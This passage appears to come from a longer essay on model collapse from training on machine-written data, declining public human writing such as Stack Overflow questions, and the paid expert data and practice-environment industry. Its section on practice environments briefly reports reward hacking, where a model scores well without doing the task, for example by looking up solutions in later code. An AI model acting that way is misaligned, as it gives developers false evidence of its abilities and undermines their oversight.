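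When a model learns separate categories instead of a curve, a category that disappears from the data is lost permanently. Suppose one tax question in a thousand concerns a converted garage, and each model learns from a thousand questions generated by its predecessor. The first batch has a 37% chance of containing no questions about converted garages. If so, the next model gives such questions a probability of zero, and no later model can produce one.

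### What happened to language models in 2024

The best-known experiment comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning the model on real Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

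They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that follow each block. This gave a dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next generation. They reported a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when they kept none of the original text, but only a minor loss when they mixed in a random 10% of it at each generation.

Later models produced more of the passages that the first model would have given a high probability, and also some that it would never have produced. They were therefore losing true rare cases and adding false ones. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

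The training did damage the models, but those trained only on copies still did much better than the untuned model's 115. Part of the loss probably came from the researchers' use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it leaves out unusual text by design as well as by chance. The researchers' conclusion concerned "indiscriminate" use of machine-written data, and they recommended keeping access to the original source and to new human data.

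### Adding data instead of replacing it

Developers still have the existing web when they train a new model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on the new stories plus all the earlier ones.

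The table gives the models' loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and 2.39 to about 11.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, adding | Fourth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, favouring likely words when it writes | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
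| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Every model got worse when machine-written stories replaced the old ones, but none did when the new stories were added to the old. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because the smallest model's loss still rose to 2.18 when the machine-written replacement set was as large as the old and new stories combined.

The models with added machine-written data also received more training steps, so the falling losses in the third column are not evidence that the data helped. In a version with a fifth of the stories, the first model had a loss of 2.56. Adding three machine-written sets lowered the loss to 2.28, but going through the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99.

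GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests whether models stay close to a fixed body of text, whoever wrote it. Results also varied by type of data. With pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when the researchers kept the old images, and details such as glasses became rarer.

### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The simplest version of their argument estimates a single number. Let $Y_t$ be the estimate after $t$ rounds. Each round, the latest model produces a new batch of data centred on its own estimate, with a fresh sampling error $U_t$. If the next estimate is the average of all batches so far, then

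$$Y_t = \frac{(t-1)\,Y_{t-1} + (Y_{t-1} + U_t)}{t} = Y_{t-1} + \frac{U_t}{t}.$$

The new error enters with weight $1/t$ because the new batch is only one of $t$. Squared errors therefore add up as

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64,$$

times the squared error of the first model. In full linear regression, that first error is $s^2 d/(T-d-1)$, where $s^2$ is the noise in the data, $d$ the number of inputs and $T$ the number of examples in a batch. The same bound of $\pi^2/6$ applies.

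If each batch of machine-written data replaces the last, each round adds its full error, and after 100 rounds the squared error is 100 times its first-round value. It reaches about 5 times that value if each replacement set is larger than the one before, and 1.63 times if new batches are added to the existing data instead.

Keeping the error bounded does not mean the model improves. A hundred batches of real data would have cut the squared error to about a hundredth of its first value, while one real batch and 99 machine-written ones leave it 63% above that value. The model gets no better as its dataset grows a hundredfold, which fits well with the dependence argument's prediction of slower gains.

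### A floor under the error, and eight meanings of collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, came to a conclusion that sounds much worse: even 1% of machine-written data can stop larger datasets from helping. They also study linear regression, with $n$ examples in total, of which a share $p$ is machine-written. When there are many examples for each input, the error is approximately

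$$E \approx s^2\,\frac{d}{n} + p^2 c^2 .$$

Here $c^2$ measures how far the rule behind the machine-written data differs from the true rule. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below a fixed level.

At a machine-written share of 1%, however, the floor is only a ten-thousandth of $c^2$, because the formula squares the share. If $c^2$ and the noise $s^2$ are equal, the floor is as large as ordinary sampling error only when there are 10,000 examples per input. At a share of one half, the floor is 2,500 times higher. In tests with GPT-2 models on children's stories, moderate amounts of machine-written text slowed the gains from more data, and Dohmatob and colleagues expect an eventual plateau. *A Tale of Tails* (2024), by the same group, describes further effects, including the loss of skills that earlier models had.

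This doesn't contradict the bound for added data, because error can stop falling without rising forever. The papers seem to conflict largely because they use "collapse" for different things. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and counted eight definitions. Some researchers mean any increase in error over a model trained on real data, some mean error that grows without limit, and others mean the loss of rare cases. In one experiment on pictures of faces, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted that as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's group cited the same graph as evidence that adding data avoids collapse.

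Schaeffer and colleagues then ask which results apply to developers who keep their old data, collect more each year and filter it better. They expect no catastrophic rise in error. They do expect some rare cases to be lost, though they can't say how many or how quickly. They also note that total collapse to a single category takes a number of generations proportional to the size of the dataset, so with a dataset the size of the web it would take trillions of models. This is reassuring only about total collapse. The loss that matters to the owner of a converted garage is the loss of rare cases, and a case that appears once in a dataset can vanish in one generation, however large the dataset is.

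### How much new human data is enough

Recent work has moved from the extremes to mixtures. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, suppose that a share $\alpha$ of each new batch copies the latest model, the rest comes from the world, and nobody can tell which is which. They average everything, as above. If $\alpha$ is at most one half, squared error falls in proportion to $1/t$, the same rate as with real data alone. Above one half, it falls in proportion to

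$$\frac{1}{t^{\,2(1-\alpha)}} .$$

With 90% machine-written data, halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for real data. If all the data is machine-written, the error never halves, and the developer would do better to use only the first batch.

These results apply to simple averaging, and better methods exist. For tasks that sort cases into two classes, Amin and colleagues prove that ordinary training can stall once more than half of new data is machine-written. They also construct methods that keep improving as long as the share of real data is above zero. The proofs ignore computing requirements, and the methods may need an impractical amount of computing. Even so, a mostly machine-written web would not by itself end progress as long as some real data kept arriving.

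*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that keeping a model stable takes a higher ratio of human to machine-written data than earlier work implied. Its theorem gives a ratio that is sufficient, but not necessarily the smallest that would work. With ten equally common outcomes and perfect training, that ratio is about 200 human items per machine-written one. But in the paper's underlying equation, a model that samples in proportion to its own probabilities returns to the human distribution with any positive amount of human data.

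The required amount of human data does rise when the model favours its likeliest outputs. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples outputs in proportion to their probability, and at lower values it picks the likelier ones more often. By the same equation, keeping the ten outcomes equally common at a temperature of 0.5 takes at least as much human data as machine-written data. So how a model writes its data can matter as much as how much it writes, which is consistent with the jump to a loss of 5.82 in the children's stories.

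Models that learn from other companies' models still need an outside source of data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents models as a network in which an arrow means that one model learns from another. Errors stay under control if every model's sources lead back, directly or through others, to stable data. A model with a stable source can still collapse if it also learns from a bad one. In one of the paper's examples, the bad source is a second model that trains only on its own output, and both models collapse.

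### Selecting outputs with a judge

In the experiments described so far, each model learned from the unfiltered output of the previous one. Developers usually discard bad output before training on the rest, which can change the result completely.

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues used 200,000 solved examples to train a model to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. When the model gave a single answer for a new matrix, it was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it gave fifty candidates, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time. However, the model's own probabilities did not identify the accurate candidate, as the one it rated most probable was within 1% only 19.2% of the time.

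They then had the model label millions of new matrices and trained new models on those labels. A model trained on ten million unchecked examples, fifty times the original number, performed worse than the model that had labeled them. When a program kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

The judge can make mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, $r$ the probability that the judge keeps a right answer, and $w$ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Right answers outnumber wrong ones after selection if $(1-p)\,r > p\,w$, or

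$$p < \frac{1}{1 + w/r} .$$

For tasks with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that a model trained on the selected data is always right below this limit and always wrong above it. If the generator is wrong 80% of the time, the judge must keep right answers at no less than four times the rate at which it keeps wrong ones. In the matrix experiment, a less selective judge was enough. New models began to beat the generator when the judge kept every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones, perhaps because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another and so don't all push the model toward the same mistake.

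Selection works because it adds information about which answers are right. The generator could already produce many right answers but lacked this information. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, much less than a worked solution, but a program can give ten million verdicts. Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker uses the same kind of information.

The source of a judge's information is less clear when no program can compute the answer. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise news, using an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. The model then summarised the whole collection. A model trained on the best eighth of these machine-written summaries beat one trained on all the professional summaries. However, the judge chose the best summaries by counting how many words each shared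 with the professional one. The selection therefore passed on information from human work, which makes the result weaker evidence against premise 4 than it appears.

The results were weaker without those summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but it was only about as good as random selection at choosing among summaries. Llama 2 did better when choosing among its own summaries, and the model trained on its choices outperformed the original. The researchers attribute that gain to the extra articles, written by journalists, which added new information even though the summaries were machine-written.

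A judge also limits how far the model can go. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, started with 500 images of handwritten digits and retrained a model on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits deteriorated badly without a judge, but with one they became about as clear as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. In their mathematical analysis, however, repeated selection draws the model towards whatever the judge treats as correct. The judge's strictness affects how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. If the judge is biased, early gains level off and can reverse.

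Silver and Sutton made a similar objection to human raters, and it applies to any judge with fixed standards. A model can still improve a lot when its judge is a proof checker, but it may have little room to improve when its judge is another language model trained on much the same text.

### When the old data goes out of date

Displacement leaves the old human data in place, so experiments that replace all of it with machine-written data overstate the danger for a task that doesn't change. A developer can add machine-written articles to those that human tax preparers wrote before they were displaced and expect limited harm. If the new model is worse, the developer still has the old one. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as generally irreversible, but that applies to successive models trained without the original data, and a developer who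 has kept the data can start again.

For a fixed task, then, the realistic risk is that progress stops. Unchecked machine-written data gives a model almost nothing new, as the repeated children's stories suggest. Premise 4 is right to that extent, but it fails where a judge can tell good output from bad better than the generator can.

A change in the world is harder on the model, because the old data that protected it now holds it back. Shumailov and colleagues, Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Amin and colleagues all keep the truth fixed. But the averaging rule is easy to extend to a truth that jumps once, as when a legislature rewrites the deduction for working at home. If a share $\alpha$ of each later batch copies the model and the rest reflects the new rule, the gap $g_t$ between the model and the new truth shrinks according to

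$$g_t = \left(1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{t}\right) g_{t-1} .$$

To halve the gap, the dataset must double if all new data is real, but grow about a thousandfold if 90% of new data is machine-written. The gap closes more slowly in the second case because the machine-written data keeps repeating the old rule and the developer keeps storing it.

The obvious remedy is to replace the old data with each new batch. The gap then halves in about seven rounds, even when 90% of the data is machine-written. But sampling error increases, settling at about five times that of a single batch. With no new real data, the gap never closes, whether the old data is kept or replaced.

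When a tax reform rewrites a deduction, old articles about that deduction become wrong, but arithmetic, English and most of the tax code stay the same. Developers therefore need to discard only a small part of their training data. For that part, as in the replacement experiments, the model has only new material to learn from.

That material doesn't have to come from people. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, whoever wrote it. An accountant's article about the repealed deduction is synthetic by that definition. If such articles make up 90% of what a model reads on the subject, its error cannot fall below 81% of $c^2$. A tax return prepared by software under the new rule, then examined and accepted by the tax authority, could be much closer to the truth than the article.

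The judge also has to be updated when the law changes. If a developer selects machine-written returns with a grading model that predates the reform, the analysis by Yi and colleagues implies that each round of training will pull the new model back towards the old law. Stricter selection would not help. A person or another system has to give the judge the new rule, including how the authority now treats a garage. The matrix experiment would be an easy way to measure the effect of leaving the judge out of date. Researchers could change the required calculation after a few generations, update the judge in only one of two otherwise identical runs, and compare how quickly each recovers.

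## How much people still produce, in public and for pay

Old human writing protects a model's performance on tasks that stay the same, but a model needs new material wherever the world changes. Some of that material, such as posts on public forums, is easy to count. Paid work for AI companies is mostly confidential, so figures for it come from leaked accounts, interviews, investors and the firms that sell the work, and are less reliable.

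### How long the public stock will last

The best-known estimate of how much public human text is good enough for training comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the amount at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure accounts for training on the same text more than once. They forecast, with 80% confidence, that developers would begin using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

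The date when the text runs out depends heavily on how developers train their models. If they choose the model and dataset sizes that perform best for a given amount of computing, which takes about 20 tokens per parameter, the text would last until about 2028. Many developers instead train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining in this way would use up the stock by 2027 at a factor of five, and by 2025 at a factor of a hundred.

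The size of the stock matters less than the wide range of estimates suggests, because training sets grow quickly. According to Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, the training sets of language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, a stock ten times as large would last only 2.3 years longer. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, it would last almost six years longer.

In 2022 the group had wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It had assumed that about half of such text was books, papers and other curated writing, but later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, can train models even better. Other experiments showed that models can train on the same text several times without much harm. Based on these findings, the group moved its estimate to about 2028.

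Epoch AI still thought in 2025 that training runs could use up public human text before 2030, but did not expect this to stop training from growing. Images, video and audio might multiply the public stock of data by ten or more, though it is unclear how much they would add to the abilities people pay for. Developers were also moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which needs much less human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained to reason on tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers. The model's attempts at them came to trillions of tokens, or roughly 100,000 machine-written tokens for each human one. In another sign of this shift, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing for pretraining than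 the model before it, although earlier generations had each been about a hundred times larger than the last.

R1 had already been pretrained on human text, so its ratio covers only what a developer needs after that stage. The leading companies stopped disclosing their training data around the time ChatGPT came out, so outsiders can't tell how close these companies are to using up the stock. A developer that used it up could still enlarge its models while keeping the text fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing before the gains levelled off.

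### The questions programmers stopped posting

The stock estimate is little help in judging displacement, which would reduce the flow of new writing. The clearest record of that flow comes from Stack Overflow, the programmers' forum that Sharma and Li studied. PPC Land, a marketing news site, has published counts from the forum's public database.

| Year | New questions | Average change per year since the row above |
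|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −4% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

The number of questions per month peaked at 207,204 in March 2014 and had fallen to 1,442 by July 2026. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

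The decline clearly began before ChatGPT. Many newcomers found the forum unfriendly, and PPC Land cites research in which 49% of a sample of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the moderators went on strike in 2023 and that the site changed its rules on AI content, so AI cannot account for the whole decline after 2022. But a simple projection suggests that AI, or something else new, caused most of it. If questions had kept falling by 15% a year, the steeper of the two earlier rates, programmers would have posted about 820,000 in 2025 instead of the actual 109,000.

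Several groups have tried to isolate the effect of ChatGPT, and *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) collects their published estimates. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with other websites and found a 25% fall in activity. Xue and colleagues compared groups within Stack Overflow and found an average fall of 14%, rising to 27.9% over time, although an earlier version of their study gave 2.6%. These estimates vary enough to warrant caution about any one of them.

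Which questions disappeared also matters for training. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 questions a day about Python programming over five years, 54,600 in all, and had a language model sort them by difficulty. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, while the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from subjects that already had many posts, where a model trained on those posts would be most useful.

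The size of that shift is less certain than its direction. Han and colleagues checked the sorting model against 124 questions, out of 324, that four human raters had all put in the same class. The raters disagreed about the other 200, so the borders between the classes must be blurred. A second measure, which counts the branches and loops in the code that people post, rose only about 4.9% above its earlier trend across 13 languages.

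Advanced questions can make up a larger share of all questions and still fall in number, because the total has shrunk so much. If the shares for Python held across the whole site, programmers posted about 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025, a fall of almost 90%. Sharma and Li found a small rise in unfamiliar questions, but their data ended in 2023, so it offers little reassurance about later years.

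The mix of people answering questions on Stack Overflow also changed after ChatGPT's release. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) sorted users by what they had done in the year before the release. Those who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers in the following year, while those who had mostly asked questions began to write more. The former askers' answers came to resemble GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, and were accepted less often than before. Stack Overflow bans machine-written posts, but some of what still looks like human data there may be chatbot output that people pasted in.

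### Reddit, control groups and pretended launches

Ibrahim and Zaki found no such decline on Reddit, a much larger site divided into communities by subject. They followed 26 communities where people ask for facts or procedures, such as those for legal advice, computer trouble and tax. They compared these with 90 hobby communities, for subjects such as knitting and houseplants, where people mostly chat and post photographs and projects. The hobby communities serve as a control group because a chatbot can answer a tax question but can't easily replace showing someone a finished jumper.

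The method is called difference-in-differences. Let $\Delta_{\text{info}}$ be the average change in the logarithm of monthly posts in the informational communities, and $\Delta_{\text{hobby}}$ the same for the hobby communities. The estimated effect is

$$\delta = \Delta_{\text{info}} - \Delta_{\text{hobby}} .$$

Because the method compares informational posts with hobby posts, anything that affects the whole site, such as a new app or a bad month for the company, cancels out. If informational posts fell by 10% and hobby posts by 14%, for example, the result would be a relative rise of nearly 5%. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the six months from December 2022 with the same six months a year earlier, which also removes seasonal effects. They found that informational posts rose 5.1% relative to hobby posts. The range of uncertainty around that estimate excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

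A control group is only useful if the two kinds of community would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT's release. To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the whole calculation as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier placebo dates. Since it hadn't, a good method should show no effect. For the informational communities, the average false effect was close to zero.

Six communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, had been shrinking by about 18% a year for at least five years when ChatGPT launched. After the launch, their posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities, and by the usual statistical test the result was very unlikely to be chance. But the average fall at the placebo dates was almost the same. Without that comparison, the long-running decline could be mistaken for people taking their questions to ChatGPT.

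Ibrahim and Zaki argue that such drift could explain why earlier studies disagree. Some types of Reddit community drifted apart by about a quarter in a single year with no event at all, which is as large as the biggest published estimate of ChatGPT's effect. Their argument is persuasive for the early estimates from Stack Overflow but not for the later decline, because questions there fell by an average of 57% a year between 2022 and 2025, far more than any drift found at the placebo dates.

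The Reddit result also has limits. Its main comparison ends in May 2023, when few people used chatbots for much. A second comparison, of 2024–25 with 2021–22, shows informational posts up by 24% relative to the controls. But during that time Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and introduced AI summaries above its search results, so the researchers do not attribute the rise to ChatGPT. Hobbyists also ask chatbots questions, such as why a houseplant is dying, and if both kinds of community lost the same share of their posts, the comparison would not show the loss.

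Still, a large fall on Reddit would probably have shown up in at least one of the two periods. The sites may differ because people want different things from them. Someone with a failing program wants it to run, while someone with a difficult landlord may also want to hear from a person who has had one. Ibrahim and Zaki also suggest that Stack Overflow's strict rules push people with borderline questions towards chatbots. Premise 3 of the dependence argument, that automation displaces the work and the new data it produces, therefore looks right for routine programming help but, so far, wrong for advice on tax and law.

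### Wikipedia and the machine-written share

Evidence on Wikipedia suggests a milder change. PPC Land reports that visits by people fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because of automated programs that collect pages. Visits measure reading rather than editing, though some readers become editors. Han and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both cite studies in which editing weakened most on subjects that a chatbot covers well. The pattern resembles Stack Overflow's, but activity on Wikipedia has not collapsed. Wikipedia's editors summarise what others have published, so even a healthy Wikipedia would not replace lost first-hand answers.

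Counting posts also assumes that people wrote them. If machine-written posts had replaced human ones on Reddit, the totals could have stayed level while people left. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore ran a detector over 274,411 posts. Such programs are unreliable judges of any single post and tend to accuse people writing in a second language, so the researchers used only average scores and again subtracted the change in the hobby communities. They then had four language models write posts of the same kind, to see how far machine-written text raises the score. If it raises the score by $S$ on average, a relative rise of $\delta$ in a community's mean score implies that the machine-written share has grown by

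$$\frac{\delta}{S}$$

more than in the controls. The measured rise was 0.053, and $S$ ranged from 2.48 for the easiest model to detect to 1.56 for the hardest, which gives between 2.1 and 3.4 percentage points. To conceal the smallest decline that anyone had reported for Reddit, 8.3%, the share would have had to grow by 5.1 points. For three of the four models the margin of error reaches past that threshold, so the test makes a hidden decline unlikely without excluding it.

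The replies were harder to judge. A second detector found no relative rise in machine-written replies, but neither detector could reliably recognise replies by two of the four models. Both detectors could easily miss a reply that someone pasted in from a newer chatbot.

None of this gives the total share of machine-written text, even on Reddit, because the method measures only whether one group of communities gained more of it than another. Ibrahim and Zaki decline to estimate more than that. Posts from 2024–25 scored about the same as posts from 2021–22, which suggests that machines had not taken over the longer posts in these communities. That result can't safely be extended to the whole web. Reddit communities have moderators and members who complain, whereas sites that depend on search traffic have a strong incentive to publish pages that cost nothing to write. An estimate for the whole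 web would also depend on which models' text researchers used to calibrate the detector, and text from the newest models is the hardest to detect.

Developers mainly need to know whether the machine-written share is above about one half, because beyond that level machine-written text slows learning in the averaging model of Amin and colleagues. Developers can avoid much of the problem by taking new text from places where people still write most of it.

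### Questions that moved into chat windows

Developers probably now ask chatbots most of the questions they no longer post on Stack Overflow, so those questions reach the companies that run the chatbots. PPC Land cites the forum's survey of developers, in which 84% of respondents used AI tools in their work and 51% of professionals used them daily. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. That is about 36 trillion a year, or an eighth of the estimated stock of public human text, and usage has grown since.

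But nearly all of those tokens are the model's own words. A typical Stack Overflow page has a question, answers from several people, and votes that show which answer worked, while a chatbot conversation has the question and the chatbot's answer. When a question moves to a chatbot, no expert writes an answer to it.

A conversation with a chatbot can show what a user tried next, which forums rarely captured. A programmer runs the suggested code, pastes in the error message, gets a correction and tries again. The conversation then records both the attempts and the results of running them, which may be more useful than a polished answer. Tax advice gives the company much less feedback, because someone who learns years later whether a converted garage counts as an office has no particular reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

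Companies have the right to use much of this material. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 allowed them to train on conversations unless the user opted out. Their terms for business customers, whose accounts are used for a lot of skilled work, excluded such training by default. It isn't clear from these terms how much of the material the companies use or how much it helps. Villalobos and colleagues doubted in 2024 that developers would train on private messages at scale, both for legal reasons and because the messages are split among competing companies. That split is less of an obstacle for chatbot conversations, since a developer already holds its own.

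Companies that own popular chatbots therefore still receive some of what people used to write in public, but university groups and new companies no longer have access to it. As Kim and colleagues point out, private conversations leave no searchable archive, and no community checks them. Public forums have begun to sell their data. Stack Overflow made an agreement with OpenAI in 2024, and PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from data licences in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Data sales of that size would hardly pay for running a forum that had lost its visitors.

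### Work that AI companies commission

Developers also pay people to produce data that would not otherwise exist. This work used to be simple labelling, such as marking the cars in a photograph or choosing the better of two short answers. Contrary Research, which studies private companies, describes a shift from fixed datasets for pretraining to examples, comparisons and practice environments for later training. The workers have changed too, and *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) describes lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates who grade models' answers.

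Mercor, the company that hired Katya, has the best-documented finances. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make AI models. In November, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it had raised another $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to serve Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

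The number of workers depends on whom one counts. Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, so nearly all of the network must be idle on a given day. That total is close to what the company's accounts imply. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article on the same documents, reports that revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year and that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which works out to about $3.7 million a day.

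It also works out to roughly $130 per contractor per day. Recruiters advertise far higher rates for some specialists, such as $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). An attorney at that rate would earn the average contractor's daily pay in 20 minutes. Most contractors must therefore earn much less per hour or work only an hour or two a day.

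Mercor has several large competitors. *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives yearly revenue of about $1.1 billion for Handshake, $1.2 billion for Surge and $1.5 billion for Scale AI, though not all for the same date. Contrary Research says Surge has more than a million labellers and experts. There are only rough guesses for the industry as a whole. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the trade, quotes investors and insiders who estimate that developers spend over $10 billion a year on data, with most of it coming from about five companies.

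The money also pays for recordings of work that nobody used to write down. Han and colleagues mention Instawork, a platform for casual work that connects companies with people who wear cameras on headbands while they cook, clean and water plants. Companies use the footage to train robots. Robots had no equivalent of the web to learn from, so this commissioned data fills a gap that existed before AI displaced anyone.

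### Practice environments, and why they wear out

A growing part of the spending goes on reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a place where a model can practise, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel site, with tasks and a way to score the results. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build, sell or use them. Prices ran from about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website to around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like the office messaging service Slack. Single tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. SemiAnalysis, which covers the AI industry, counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reports that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites.

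Mathematics and programming came first, because answers in those fields are easy to score. Barber and Denain found that office work, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, has since become a major area of growth alongside programming. Some of these tasks have a definite right answer. For others, a language model scores the attempt against a list of criteria that an expert wrote. Mercor, the largest documented seller of human judgement, bought an environment company called Deeptune in 2026, so it is also investing in practice that needs less human judgement.

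Buying a task differs from buying a page of text because a model can attempt the task hundreds of times and learn from each result. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend $2,400 on computing for each task in training. But a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, since every attempt gets the same score. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore need harder tasks as their models improve, and at present they mostly pay people to invent them.

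The dependence argument originally held that models need people's answers. The need for ever harder tasks gives it a new form, in which models need people to write new problems because the last set becomes too easy for each new generation. That need would end if models could write good tasks themselves, and it would become harder to meet if only a few people could write tasks that were hard enough.

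Quality is another difficulty. Several interviewees were most concerned about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the code. They said that sellers find experts easily enough but struggle to supervise them. One researcher asked how a buyer could make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs". Contractors have the same tools as everyone else, and deadlines may give them a reason to use them. Kim and colleagues found AI-like answers even on Stack Overflow, where people aren't paid to answer.

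The worry is serious because experts who rely on chatbots may not supply the new information that developers are paying for. An expert who has a chatbot draft an answer and then corrects its mistakes still adds new information, but if he submits the draft unread, the developer has paid for output from its own model or a competitor's. Developers can partly protect themselves by assigning tasks that current models fail, since a contractor who relies on a chatbot would fail them too. This helps less with grading, where a plausible verdict is hard to distinguish from a carefully considered one.

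### Why developers keep paying

The companies that buy this work see the results of their own training, and they have every reason to stop buying it if it adds nothing. Such fast growth in revenue from this work is therefore good evidence that the people who know most about current models still find human data worth buying, and evidence against any claim that developers can already do without people altogether.

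Developers' spending on human work is weak evidence that progress depends on people in the long run. Those who argue that models can learn by trial and error also expect developers to pay for problems and checkers, at least until models can produce their own. Farboodi and colleagues would call much of this spending a cold start. Spending would therefore rise whether or not the dependence on people lasts, and the total does not separate payment for answers, which a model imitates, from payment for tasks, which it attempts. A developer may also buy an expert's time only to keep up with a competitor that already has.

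Revenue also depends on price. If a developer replaces ten labellers with one lawyer at ten times the pay, spending stays the same while the hours of human work fall by 90%. A better measure would be the number of expert hours that developers buy for a given improvement on a fixed set of tasks, counted separately for work with and without an automatic checker. Developers could calculate this, but they keep such figures secret. Mercor's forecasts offer a small hint. According to 茄子, the company expects model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more testing and training services to AI start-ups and to large companies in other industries. Foody argues that every company has its own procedures and standards, which no model can know in advance. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and if he is right, companies would still need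 human data even with better general models.

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues proposed using developers' relative spending on computing and data as an indicator. Developers were spending far more on computing at the time, and the researchers expected this to reverse if data ever became the bottleneck. It has not reversed. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion in 2026, which is more than the rough estimate of what the whole industry pays people for data each year.

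## Experiments in which models learn by trial and checking

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models can set their own practice tasks and check whether they have solved them, which would free developers from buying ever harder tasks. The tests have used small language models, mostly in mathematics and programming. The models improve without human-written problems, but so far the improvement has levelled off or reversed.

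### One round of training

Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker works in rounds:

1. The model receives a problem and makes several attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
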